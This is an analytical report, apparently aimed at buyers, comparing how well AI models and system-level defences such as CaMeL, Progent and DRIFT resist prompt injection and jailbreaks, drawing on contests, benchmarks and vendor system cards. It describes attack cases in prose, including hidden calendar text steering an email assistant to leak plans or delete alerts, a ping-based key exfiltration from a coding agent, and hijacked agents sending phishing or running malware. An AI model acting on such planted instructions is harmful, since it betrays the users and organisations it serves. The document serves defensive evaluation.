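Attacks that beat a more robust model also tended to beat less robust ones, but they carried over much less well in the other direction. The 44 attacks in the collection that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. This pattern suggests that the contest measured something fairly general. If each model had its own peculiar weaknesses, the ranking would depend on which attacks the testers chose. The evidence from Opus 4.5 is limited, though, because 44 attacks are few and may come from a handful of people.

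### Capability as a guide to robustness

Dziemian and colleagues also checked whether more capable models were harder to hijack. They compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The correlation was −0.31, where −1 would be a perfect negative linear relationship and 0 would be no linear relationship. Science scores therefore accounted for about a tenth of the variation in attack success rates. The *p*-value was 0.3, meaning that if there were no relationship, a sample of 13 models would still show a correlation at least this strong about three times in ten.

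Capability and robustness may still be related. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, which includes both a strong relationship and none. The contest also included only fairly capable models, and a narrow range of ability makes any relationship harder to see. Even so, models with similar capability scores can differ in robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and the way its developer trained it matter more than raw capability.

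Within a family, they found some sign that the more capable models were safer. Opus 4.5 did better than Sonnet 4.5, which did slightly better than the small Haiku 4.5. Later figures from Anthropic suggest that this pattern does not hold generally, so a buyer who has already chosen a developer cannot simply take its best model. The table gives attack success rates for three Anthropic models in July 2026, all with reasoning on and without the extra protections that the company adds to its products. Sonnet 5 is smaller than the other two.

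| Test of hidden instructions | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's benchmark, within 15 tries | 5.9% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Operating a computer, per attempt | 2.25% | 0.54% | 0.82% |
| Coding, per attempt | 0.31% | 0.56% | 0.45% |
| Using a browser, per attempt | 0.93% | 3.70% | 29.7% |

Sonnet 5 was the easiest of the three to hijack in the first two tests and the hardest in the other two. The differences in coding are tiny, and the computer test had only 14 scenarios. The browser result is harder to dismiss, because attacks worked on Mythos 5 about 30 times as often as on Sonnet 5. Red-teamers had developed those attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and Mythos may share more of its weaknesses than Sonnet does. Even so, a company that bought the more powerful model for browsing, assuming it would also be safer, would have made a mistake.

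Anthropic later repeated the coding test with a stronger automated attacker and reports that 19% of the attacker's attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5 and 91% against Opus 5. Part of this gap may come from a filter for cyber misuse. When the filter blocks a request to Opus 5, an older model, Opus 4.8, can answer instead, and Opus 4.8 was much easier to hijack in the earlier coding test. When a weaker attacker was used on the same coding scenarios, Opus 4.8 handled 57% of the requests meant for Opus 5, while Sonnet 5 answered all of its own. An organisation that chooses Opus 5 can therefore sometimes get the weaker robustness of Opus 4.8.

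The robustness ranking of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 variants, Sol, Terra and Luna, depends on the test. On Gray Swan's benchmark, an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna, so Sol, the most capable variant, was also the most robust. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports the opposite order in OpenAI's own tests of attacks through tools and outside content, with success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Those differences are small enough that the three variants may be about equally robust against such attacks. But a buyer who saw only OpenAI's results could miss the greater risk that Gray Swan found in the cheaper variants, Terra and Luna.

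There is similar evidence about security more broadly. F5 Labs (2026) found in July that the latest flagship models averaged roughly 38% to 53% on performance, while their scores on its security index ranged from 16.25 for Grok 4.3 to 93.08 for Sonnet 5. F5 sells security products, so it benefits when buyers believe models alone are not safe enough, but its finding that security varies far more than performance fits what Gray Swan found using different methods.

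In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) point out that jailbreak tests usually give each model a single message, and that meta-analyses have linked results on these tests to growing capability rather than real progress on safety. If so, a single-message benchmark may partly repeat what a buyer already knows from capability scores. Conley and Chang, who work at Cisco, a company that sells security products, also tested models over several turns of conversation and got a different ranking. A jailbreak score is therefore most useful when the test resembles how an attacker would approach the buyer's own product.

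The best evidence that capability does help comes from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). Reflection compared its open-weight model Beam with ten others by planting the same fixed message in the material each model read. The five models that completed the most office, banking and similar tasks when not under attack were also the five hijacked least often, each less than 1% of the time. On this test, a buyer could have done well by picking one of the most capable models.

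Capability was a much poorer guide to robustness among the rest. When there was no attack, Beam completed 87.6% of the tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash 85.6% and Inkling 1T 83.5%. The planted message hijacked Beam 3.1% of the time, DeepSeek V4 Flash 17.9% and Inkling 43.4%. A buyer would hardly notice the four-point difference in capability between Beam and Inkling, but would have good reason to care that Inkling was hijacked fourteen times as often. Even if robustness is related to capability, the case for counting it holds as long as models that are about equally capable can still differ a lot in robustness.

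### Whether the order held in 2026

Most companies choosing a model today would not consider any of the 13 in the original contest. Gray Swan has kept running new rounds, and Reflection AI lists one in the first quarter of 2026 and others in April, June, July and August. Gray Swan selects attacks from these contests that work on many models and tries them on newer models that the contestants had not attacked. The results therefore measure how well new models resist known attacks, but they don't show how well those models would hold up if skilled people set out to break them in particular.

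For the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. The best model from another developer was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 20.0%. A single try against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 tries against Opus 5. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who drew attention to these figures in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), wrote that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. Even if no model is immune, buyers can still benefit from knowing which one blocks more known attacks.

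Gray Swan then combined attacks from the first two quarters into a larger benchmark of 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios. Anthropic reports that attacks succeeded within 15 tries 1.0% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1, 4.8% against Opus 5 and 6.5% against Claude Fable 5. The lowest rate for another developer's model was 9.2%, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Most other models had rates between 24% and 53%.

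Anthropic's models came first in the original contest and in both later comparisons, but the order of the other developers changed. Google had the model with the worst record in 2025, but by mid-2026 it had the best one outside Anthropic. OpenAI's models were among the most robust in 2025, but early in 2026 they were behind Meta's. A buyer who relied on the previous year's ranking could have avoided Google just as it was improving.

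Comparing figures from different rounds is also a mistake. Opus 5's rate rose from 2.0% to 4.8% between the two rounds, but this doesn't mean the model had become weaker. Gray Swan had added new attacks and scenarios, and the second test let the older Opus 4.8 answer some of the requests. Comparing Opus 5's later figure with Mythos 5's 2.6% from the earlier round would make Mythos 5 look more robust, although Opus 5 had the lower rate in that earlier round.

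Anthropic published these comparisons in its own system cards, and they show its models performing best. But Gray Swan ran the later tests, and some conditions were unfavourable to Anthropic. Its models ran without their special protections against hidden instructions, while other developers' models ran in their publicly available form, perhaps with extra safeguards. All the models had reasoning turned on, which removes one objection to the original contest.

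Other features of the benchmark are harder to assess. Models that contestants attacked directly tend to do worse because the attacks were developed against them, so Anthropic's later card leaves them out. This makes the comparison fairer, but a buyer may find no figure for a model on the shortlist. After the original contest, Gray Swan also gave participating developers the attacks made on their own models to help them improve, so these developers may be better prepared for later rounds. Customers benefit if developers use the data to make their models more robust in general, but if developers mainly learn to recognise Gray Swan's style of attack, the benchmark will make their models look safer than they are.

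### The comparison of DeepSeek with American models

In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison meant to influence which models people use. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes tests of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other federal agencies.

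Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away users' login details. When CAISI made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of them and the American models with 8%.

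CAISI found that one of the American models cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model to perform similarly across 13 benchmarks. If that is right, some buyers who might have accepted some of this risk for a lower price could have had better security and paid less.

There is good reason to be wary when a government agency rates foreign competitors. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and part of the agency's job was to advance American leadership in AI. Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation also measured how often models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, which is unrelated to hijacking. An agency in this position can get the answer its government wants without falsifying anything, by choosing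 the tests, the foreign models and the American models to compare them with.

The headline figure of "12 times more likely" could describe a rise from 0.5% to 6% or from 5% to 60%, which would mean very different things to a buyer. R1-0528 was also older than GPT-5, but its age probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because CAISI tested the newer V3.1 and found it no more secure.

The politics are a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere, and there is some. In the Arena, contestants broke DeepSeek V3.1 in all 29 scenarios it could attempt. This evidence is only partly independent, because CAISI helped analyse the contest. DeepSeek also releases its weights, so anyone who doubts the results can test the same models. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a study for the research organisation FAR.AI, found that the safeguards of a later model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro,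 failed 98 to 100% of the time in every domain tested.

The evidence on robustness does not support Lutnick's more general warning about foreign AI. Attacks in the Arena succeeded most often against a Google model. When Reflection AI tested models with a fixed message, all 949 attempts to hijack each of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 failed, while 32.5% of those against OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B succeeded. Reflection's own model also did worse than several Chinese rivals, so it is hard to accuse the company of favouring them. A fixed message is an easy test, and since this one comes from a public benchmark, developers may have trained their models to resist it. But the results still show that a buyer cannot judge a model's resistance to hijacking by its country of origin.

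Reflection's test also included DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the message hijacked only 0.9% of the time. The model did well against this simple hidden instruction even though its safeguards failed almost completely in FAR.AI's study. A company that wanted it to summarise supplier emails for trusted employees might care more about Reflection's figure, while one that planned to open it to the public would have more reason to worry about FAR.AI's.

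### From success rates to losses

Buyers care about how often attacks will harm them, which depends on more than the model. Let *N* be the number of malicious instructions that reach an agent in a year, *s* the share that the model follows, and *u* the share of those that the rest of the system fails to stop. The expected number of successful attacks is *N* × *s* × *u*. If *N* and *u* stay the same, switching to a model that follows malicious instructions one-seventeenth as often cuts the expected number of successful attacks to one-seventeenth.

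Suppose that 200 malicious instructions a year reach a company's email assistant, and that its other protections stop 90% of the harmful actions (both numbers are invented). At the Arena's attack success rates, the company could expect 1.7 successful attacks a year with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one every ten years with Opus 4.5. If only two such instructions arrived each year, it could expect one successful attack in about 59 years with Gemini and one in 1,000 years with Opus. Attacks would still succeed 17 times as often with Gemini, but the company would gain very little by switching.

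None of the contests or benchmarks measured *N* or *u*, and their values of *s* come from attackers who knew an unusual amount about their targets. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the absolute success rates as measures of security in real deployments. The ratio between two models' success rates is more reliable, because many of the distortions affect both, but it could also change outside the test. Someone who knows that a company uses Opus 4.5 would start with attacks that have already beaten it, and these worked at least half the time when the researchers repeated them.

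## The case for securing the system and choosing the model on other grounds

Contestants in the Arena broke every model, including Opus 4.5, the hardest to hijack. Many security specialists conclude from results like these that buyers should expect an attacker to take control of the model eventually, and should limit the harm a hijacked model can do. They would restrict the tools and data the model can reach and prevent text from strangers from influencing its decisions. If those controls work, buyers can choose whichever model does the job best for the money, because the system's safety no longer depends on the model.

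### Why buyers should expect the model to fail

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, takes much of this view. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post that its technical director David C published in December 2025, warns against the comparison with SQL injection that NIST and others draw. Developers can cure SQL injection because a database handles commands and data differently. They write a fixed query with marked gaps, and the database never runs what a visitor types into the gaps. A language model has no such gaps in its single stream of text. David C therefore thinks developers may never fully fix prompt injection, and calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. (A confused deputy is a program that someone with few permissions tricks into using its greater ones.)

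The post passes on the rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails a company cannot read its files or send messages in its name, so an assistant should not be able to do so while reading the stranger's email. David C suggests that a language model may be unsuitable if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) propose treating the model as an "untrusted component", much as a phone treats its apps. A phone stops an app from reading another app's files even if it has behaved well so far. They want the security argument to hold whichever model the system uses. They also point to image recognition, where attackers repeatedly got past defences that relied on the model itself.

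Official advice on agents has moved the same way. In May, New Zealand's cyber security agency published joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026). It advises assuming that agents may behave unexpectedly and putting containment and reversibility before efficiency, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In August, after several incidents in which models took actions nobody had authorised, the UK's NCSC urged organisations to use sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

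Christodorescu and colleagues accept that a robust model can reduce the burden on other defences, and object only to relying on it alone. David C does not tell buyers to ignore robustness either. The case for choosing a model entirely on other grounds needs a further claim, that robustness adds too little to good controls for buyers to consider it.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

One argument for that claim is that attackers can keep trying. The table applies the first section's formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* for *n* tries that each succeed with probability *p*, to the lowest and highest success rates in the Arena.

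| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | Tries needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99% | 139 |
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% | Almost 100% | 8 |

Sending a thousand emails costs very little, and an attacker who did so would almost certainly hijack either model. The company therefore seems to gain only time from the seventeenfold gap between them.

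The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which the contest results give reason to doubt. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, so contestants did not run out of ideas. But the successes were concentrated in certain scenarios. If contestants had spread their attempts evenly, each model would have faced about 500 per scenario. With independent attempts at a 0.5% success rate, they should then have broken Opus 4.5 in about 34 of the 37 scenarios, but they broke it in only 13. Uneven effort may explain some of the shortfall, but some scenarios were probably much harder to attack than others. A thousand emails might therefore be far more than an attacker needs for one task and all fail on another.

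Contestants knew far more about their targets than most attackers would, so contest rates are not real-world rates either. A real attacker who sends a thousand emails also risks detection. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. Suppose each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the company notices each failed try with probability *d* and then shuts the attacker out. The probability that the attacker succeeds before being shut out is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*). If *d* is 5% (an invented figure), that probability is 9% for the more robust model and 65% for the other. Monitoring makes robustness more valuable here, because an attacker who needs more tries is more likely to get caught.

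### An email assistant before and after

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. It describes six designs that apply this principle to varying degrees, each giving up some flexibility, and includes ten case studies, one of which is an email and calendar assistant.

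Suppose a sales manager has an AI assistant that can search her mail and calendar, and can send, move and delete messages. She asks it to send today's schedule to her boss, but an attacker has sent her a calendar invitation containing hidden text. In the ordinary design, the model reads the calendar and then decides what to do next, so the hidden text can change which actions it takes. It might email confidential plans to the attacker, delete a security alert, or add a line to the schedule asking the boss to approve a payment.

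The company now changes the design so that the model must write a plan before it reads anything. The plan is to read today's calendar and then send an email to the boss. Ordinary software carries out these two steps and rejects any others. The hidden text can still contain instructions to forward the plans or delete the alert, but both attacks fail even if the model is completely fooled. The attacker can still change the wording of the email, which comes from the calendar, so the boss could receive a request for payment that appears to come from a colleague he trusts.

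This protection depends on what the manager asks for. If she tells the assistant to clear out unimportant mail, the plan must include deleting messages, and hidden text could add the security alert to the list of messages to delete.

The company can separate the untrusted text further by using two models. A quarantined model reads the emails and has no tools. When it finds an address, for example, the software stores the address under a label. A privileged model plans the task and uses the tools, referring to the address by its label without seeing the address itself or the emails. Instructions in an email therefore can't reach the model that controls the tools. But an attacker who manipulates the quarantined model can still control what it writes.

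This weakness matters most when the manager asks the assistant to answer a stranger using information from her recent emails. The plan must then include both searching her mail and writing to a possible attacker. The stranger could hide instructions in the message to get the assistant to add more information than was openly requested, encoded in characters that do not show on the screen.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), tries to close this gap. The privileged model writes its plan as a short computer program. The software that runs it tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a security policy before each tool call. A policy could forbid the assistant from emailing private material to anyone not authorised to read it. That would stop the leak, but it would also block a legitimate reply that quotes an internal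 price list, unless the manager could approve an exception. Approval is an imperfect safeguard. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that even a vigilant person can miss invisible characters, and that tired people may approve unsafe actions.

| Attack | Ordinary design | Plan fixed in advance | Two models, data policy and approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward confidential plans to a stranger | Possible | Blocked | Blocked |
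| Delete a security alert | Possible | Blocked, unless the task involves deleting | Blocked, unless the task involves deleting and she misses it |
| Add a false request to the boss's email | Possible | Possible | Possible, if she misses it |
| Hide secrets in a reply to the attacker | Possible | Possible | Blocked, if the policy covers it |

### How much the controls protect, and what they cost

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences on five models. Their automated attacker revised its planted text over six rounds, based only on whether earlier versions had worked. PIGuard, a filter that looks for planted instructions, had stopped every fixed attack on an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, but the automated attacker succeeded 28.0% of the time. PIGuard and a similar filter, ProtectAI, also removed harmless text, so agents completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary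 tasks.

Controls on the agent's actions worked better. Progent, which limits an agent's use of tools to what the user's request requires, reduced the adaptive attacker's success rate on GPT-4o-mini from 52.4% to 7.7%. With Progent, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by at most 7 percentage points on any model. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models.

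Estimates of that loss vary widely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) puts CaMeL's task completion rate on AgentDojo at 67%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%). *AgentSys* (2026) gives almost the same completion rate with GPT-4o-mini. Both lower figures come from papers that present rival defences, whose developers had little reason to make CaMeL perform well. GPT-4o-mini is also a small, old model, and weak models struggle to write a full plan in advance.

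The best evidence for choosing the model on other grounds comes from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* by Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026). They adapted AgentDojo so that a lead agent delegates work to specialised agents, then made 949 hijacking attempts on each model, with and without CaMeL protecting every agent.

| Model | Attack success rate without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
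| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A buyer not using CaMeL had a strong reason to avoid GPT-4.1, but CaMeL narrowed the gap between the best and worst models to half a percentage point. On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. A company that uses CaMeL therefore has less reason to choose a model for its robustness and more reason to choose one for its capability.

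However, these attacks did not adapt to the defence, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's perfect score as immunity. They also found a flaw in protecting each agent separately. One agent would treat a web page as untrusted, then copy some of its text into a request to another agent, which treated the request as an instruction from its user. All the attacks that got past CaMeL worked this way. A modified version that keeps untrusted text separate from the user's instructions as they pass between agents stopped all of these attacks, but lowered completion on the industrial tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

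The choice of model still mattered with a less strict control. DRIFT, one of the defences in AutoDojo, relies partly on a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacker beat it 9.0% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 6.4% with GPT-4o-mini and 1.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5. A company using DRIFT could cut successful attacks to a sixth by moving from Gemini to Haiku. However, DRIFT also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed with Haiku from 70.2% to 45.6%.

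Agents that operate a computer are harder to protect by planning in advance, because they normally look at the screen before each step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a model write a complete plan with branches for whatever might appear. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without this protection, the agent completed 28% with it on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts. Hidden text could no longer add actions to the plan, but attackers could still exploit actions already in it. For example, they could disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent would click on it because the plan included closing cookie notices.

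The controls also use more computing power and slow agents down. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median AgentDojo task. In *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), agents took 1.2 times as long with Progent and 7.3 times as long with DRIFT. A company might accept the delay in an assistant that sorts invoices overnight, but a customer in a chat window probably would not.

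### Buyers who cannot redesign the product

Many organisations buy a finished assistant, often as part of an office suite. They may be able to stop it from sending email, or require approval for each message, but they can't split it into a privileged and a quarantined model. The supplier decides how the assistant separates instructions from data, and usually which models the buyer can choose. Buyers can ask for test results that cover the model and its controls together. If the supplier offers two models inside the same product, the controls may be identical, and robustness may be one of the few security differences the buyer can act on.

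Even organisations that build their own agents may struggle to maintain the controls. Each tool needs a policy on which data it may receive, and Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of tools could end up with inconsistent and duplicated rules. They work for a start-up and propose their own remedies, but large companies face a similar problem when managing staff permissions.

A small mistake in the rules can let an attack through. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The tool required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but it let the agent run the ping command without approval because ping normally just checks whether another computer is reachable. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and put them in the web address that ping looked up, which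 sent them to the attacker. A model that ignored the hidden instruction would have protected the keys despite the mistake.

### Tasks that depend on strangers' text

Fixing the plan in advance works well when the user says exactly what to do. Some requests, such as "Please do all the tasks I have on my TODO list" followed by a web address, leave the instructions to a document. In tests by Ma and colleagues, the fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini with no defence succeeded 87.5% of the time on such requests and at most 63.9% of the time on more specific ones. Progent and DRIFT kept the rate at or below 11% even on the open-ended requests, partly because they often allowed the agent only to read, which left it unable to do the tasks.

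CaMeL faces the same difficulty. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested it on a request to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policy checks off, the planning model wrote a program that included an action for every tool and used the file's contents to choose among them. An attacker who wrote the file could therefore control the agent, even though the planner never saw the file. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in their tests but lost most of its usefulness.

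Programming and research agents often need to work this way. A programmer may want an agent to learn to use a new service from its website, which means following a stranger's instructions. Christodorescu and colleagues acknowledge that banning agents from following such instructions would be too restrictive for many tasks, and that there is no established way to decide which ones an agent should follow. Until there is, the model has to make part of that judgement itself. A buyer who needs this kind of agent has good reason to prefer a model that is harder to fool.

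### Attacks by the buyer's own users

Limiting a model's permissions does little to stop a user who only wants it to write harmful text. The shop chatbot from the first section could write a working fake bank login page even if the shop gave it no access to email, files or customer records.

Other controls can help. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a furniture retailer whose customers might trick its chatbot into saying something embarrassing. The retailer could add a classifier that rejects questions unrelated to furniture, but a user might get past it by combining a question about sofas with a forbidden one. The retailer could instead accept only requests that resemble those on an approved list. This is safer, but the chatbot would turn away customers with legitimate questions the developers had not foreseen.

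A retailer that only needs to answer questions about deliveries and returns might accept this, and could then reasonably choose a cheap model with weak refusals. A company that offers open-ended conversation to the public has to rely much more on the model's refusals and on filters, and attackers can fool both. That company should consider resistance to jailbreaks when choosing a model, even if its chatbot can only talk.

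### Who profits from the advice

Some people who tell companies to secure the system also sell products for doing it. In Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025), an executive at the security company Oasis Security advises readers to "architect for containment rather than perfect prevention", and to surround language models with controls on identity, authorisation and data loss. NSS Labs, which tests AI protection products, argues that controls outside the model determine whether companies can use AI safely at scale, and invites readers to get in touch if they want a product tested. The research also has commercial links, as both Peters-Gill's and Foerster's teams include staff of AI Sequrity Company.

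These interests do not make the advice wrong, and government agencies with nothing to sell say much the same. But the interests do give buyers a reason to hold security products to the standard they would apply to a model. David C warns against any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. A company considering an external filter should ask how often adaptive attackers get past it and how many ordinary tasks it spoils, since PIGuard looked perfect until the attacks changed. Some of the most effective controls are also free, such as taking away an assistant's permission to send email.

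## The case against relying on published figures: how good vendors' evidence is

PIGuard stopped every attack until the attacker could revise its text. A model's record can likewise look impressive because the attacks were weak. People who hold the third view accept that robustness matters and that models differ in it, but they don't think a company should choose a supplier based on figures the supplier selected and published. They think the company should attack the candidate models itself, in the set-up it plans to use.

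### Why fixed attacks flatter a model

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, shows how much a robustness figure can depend on the attacks used. CAISI built agents on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best models at resisting the attacks in AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agents 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with red-teamers from UK AISI to write new attacks for this model, using a random selection of AgentDojo's simulated office tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on other office tasks they had set aside for testing.

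Both tests used the same model. The lower figure came from attacks that were already known, and the higher one from new attacks by people who had studied the model. Those people didn't need to know much about their targets, since the new attacks also worked on the simulated bank, travel and chat agents. A real attacker could buy access to a popular model, practise on it in private, and use the results against companies without ever having seen their systems.

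CAISI also tried five malicious tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% after one try to 80% after 25. Some tasks were much harder than others. The agents often downloaded and ran a malicious program, which can enable further attacks on the user's computer, but they were much less likely to email out the user's largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom demand. A buyer who sees only the average can't tell which of these an attacker is likely to achieve.

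Research on defences has the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had published attack success rates near zero. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The original figures may well have been accurate for the attacks tried at the time. Anthropic cites this work in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

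Even a single testing firm can produce very different figures for the same model. In Gray Swan's Arena, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time. On another Gray Swan benchmark, made up of especially strong attacks, the rate was 4.7% on one try, 33.6% within ten tries and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Anthropic's sales staff could truthfully quote 0.5% and a competitor 63%.

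### How much the test conditions matter

The Fable 5.1 card is detailed enough to show how attack success rates change when testers vary one condition at a time. Gray Swan ran two versions of its automated attacker, Shade, on the same 40 coding scenarios. It had trained the stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with the model's reasoning turned on. The probes are Anthropic's filters for planted instructions.

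| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |

Opus 5 looks much safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker, but much worse against the stronger one. The probes change the order again. A company that builds its own coding agent without them would do best with Sonnet 5, while one that buys a product with the probes built in might slightly prefer Fable 5.1. Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test and doesn't expect real attackers to do as well, because Gray Swan had trained it on the scenarios in the test. That is a fair reason to discount the 91%, but the earlier attacker had also practised on those scenarios, so it is a reason to discount the 2.68% too.

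Whether a model can reason before it acts can affect attack success rates as much as the choice of attacker does. In tests where the agent operated a computer, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.18% of the time with reasoning on and 3.57% with it off, although there were only 14 scenarios. Buyers could not have learned this from Anthropic's earlier cards. Gray Swan later found that the newer Claude models had been able to reason in the runs it had labelled "without thinking". A company that switched reasoning off to save money could therefore have relied on a figure measured with reasoning available.

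Buyers also need to know which model answered. In the test with the stronger attacker, Anthropic's cyber filter sent about 64% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1 to the older Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That result may overstate Fable 5.1's robustness, because the filter had already removed the requests that looked most like cyberattacks, and those may have been the hardest to resist. The 56.87% is still the better guide to what a customer with the same filter would experience.

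A model's figures can also change from one card to the next. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, cites an attack success rate of 0.41% for Fable 5 in coding, taken from Anthropic's June card. In September Anthropic reported 9.70%, about 24 times as high. In the September test, Opus 4.8 served 99% of the requests that got a valid response, instead of Fable 5. But the June rate for Opus 4.8 was only 2.09%, so the substitution can't account for the whole rise, and something else about the test had probably changed too. A buyer who compared the June figure with a competitor's September figure would have little idea what the difference meant.

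### Which developers' figures a buyer can compare

OpenAI publishes results from its own tests of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, and indirect attacks, which arrive through tools and documents. In August 2026, as TechRepublic reported, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October robustness scores for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% for direct attacks and 97.13% for indirect ones. If these scores are the shares of attacks the model resisted, it failed on 0.01% and 2.87%. A company building an email agent should ignore the 99.99%, because its attackers will mostly be strangers writing to its staff, and their attacks will be indirect.

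The fall from 3.77% to 2.87% is a real improvement only if OpenAI used the same attacks both times. Its direct attacks on GPT-5.6 came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI trained through self-play. In self-play, a system improves by competing against itself or a related system. A buyer should ask whether OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train the model being tested. If it did, the model will probably do better against GPT-Red than against an attacker it wasn't trained on.

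Outside tests can make an upgrade look less encouraging. According to figures Schneier quoted, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% on Gray Swan's benchmark, hardly better than the 20.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. A customer who upgraded for better protection against such attacks would have gained almost nothing on this measure, even if the new model had become much better at resisting its own users.

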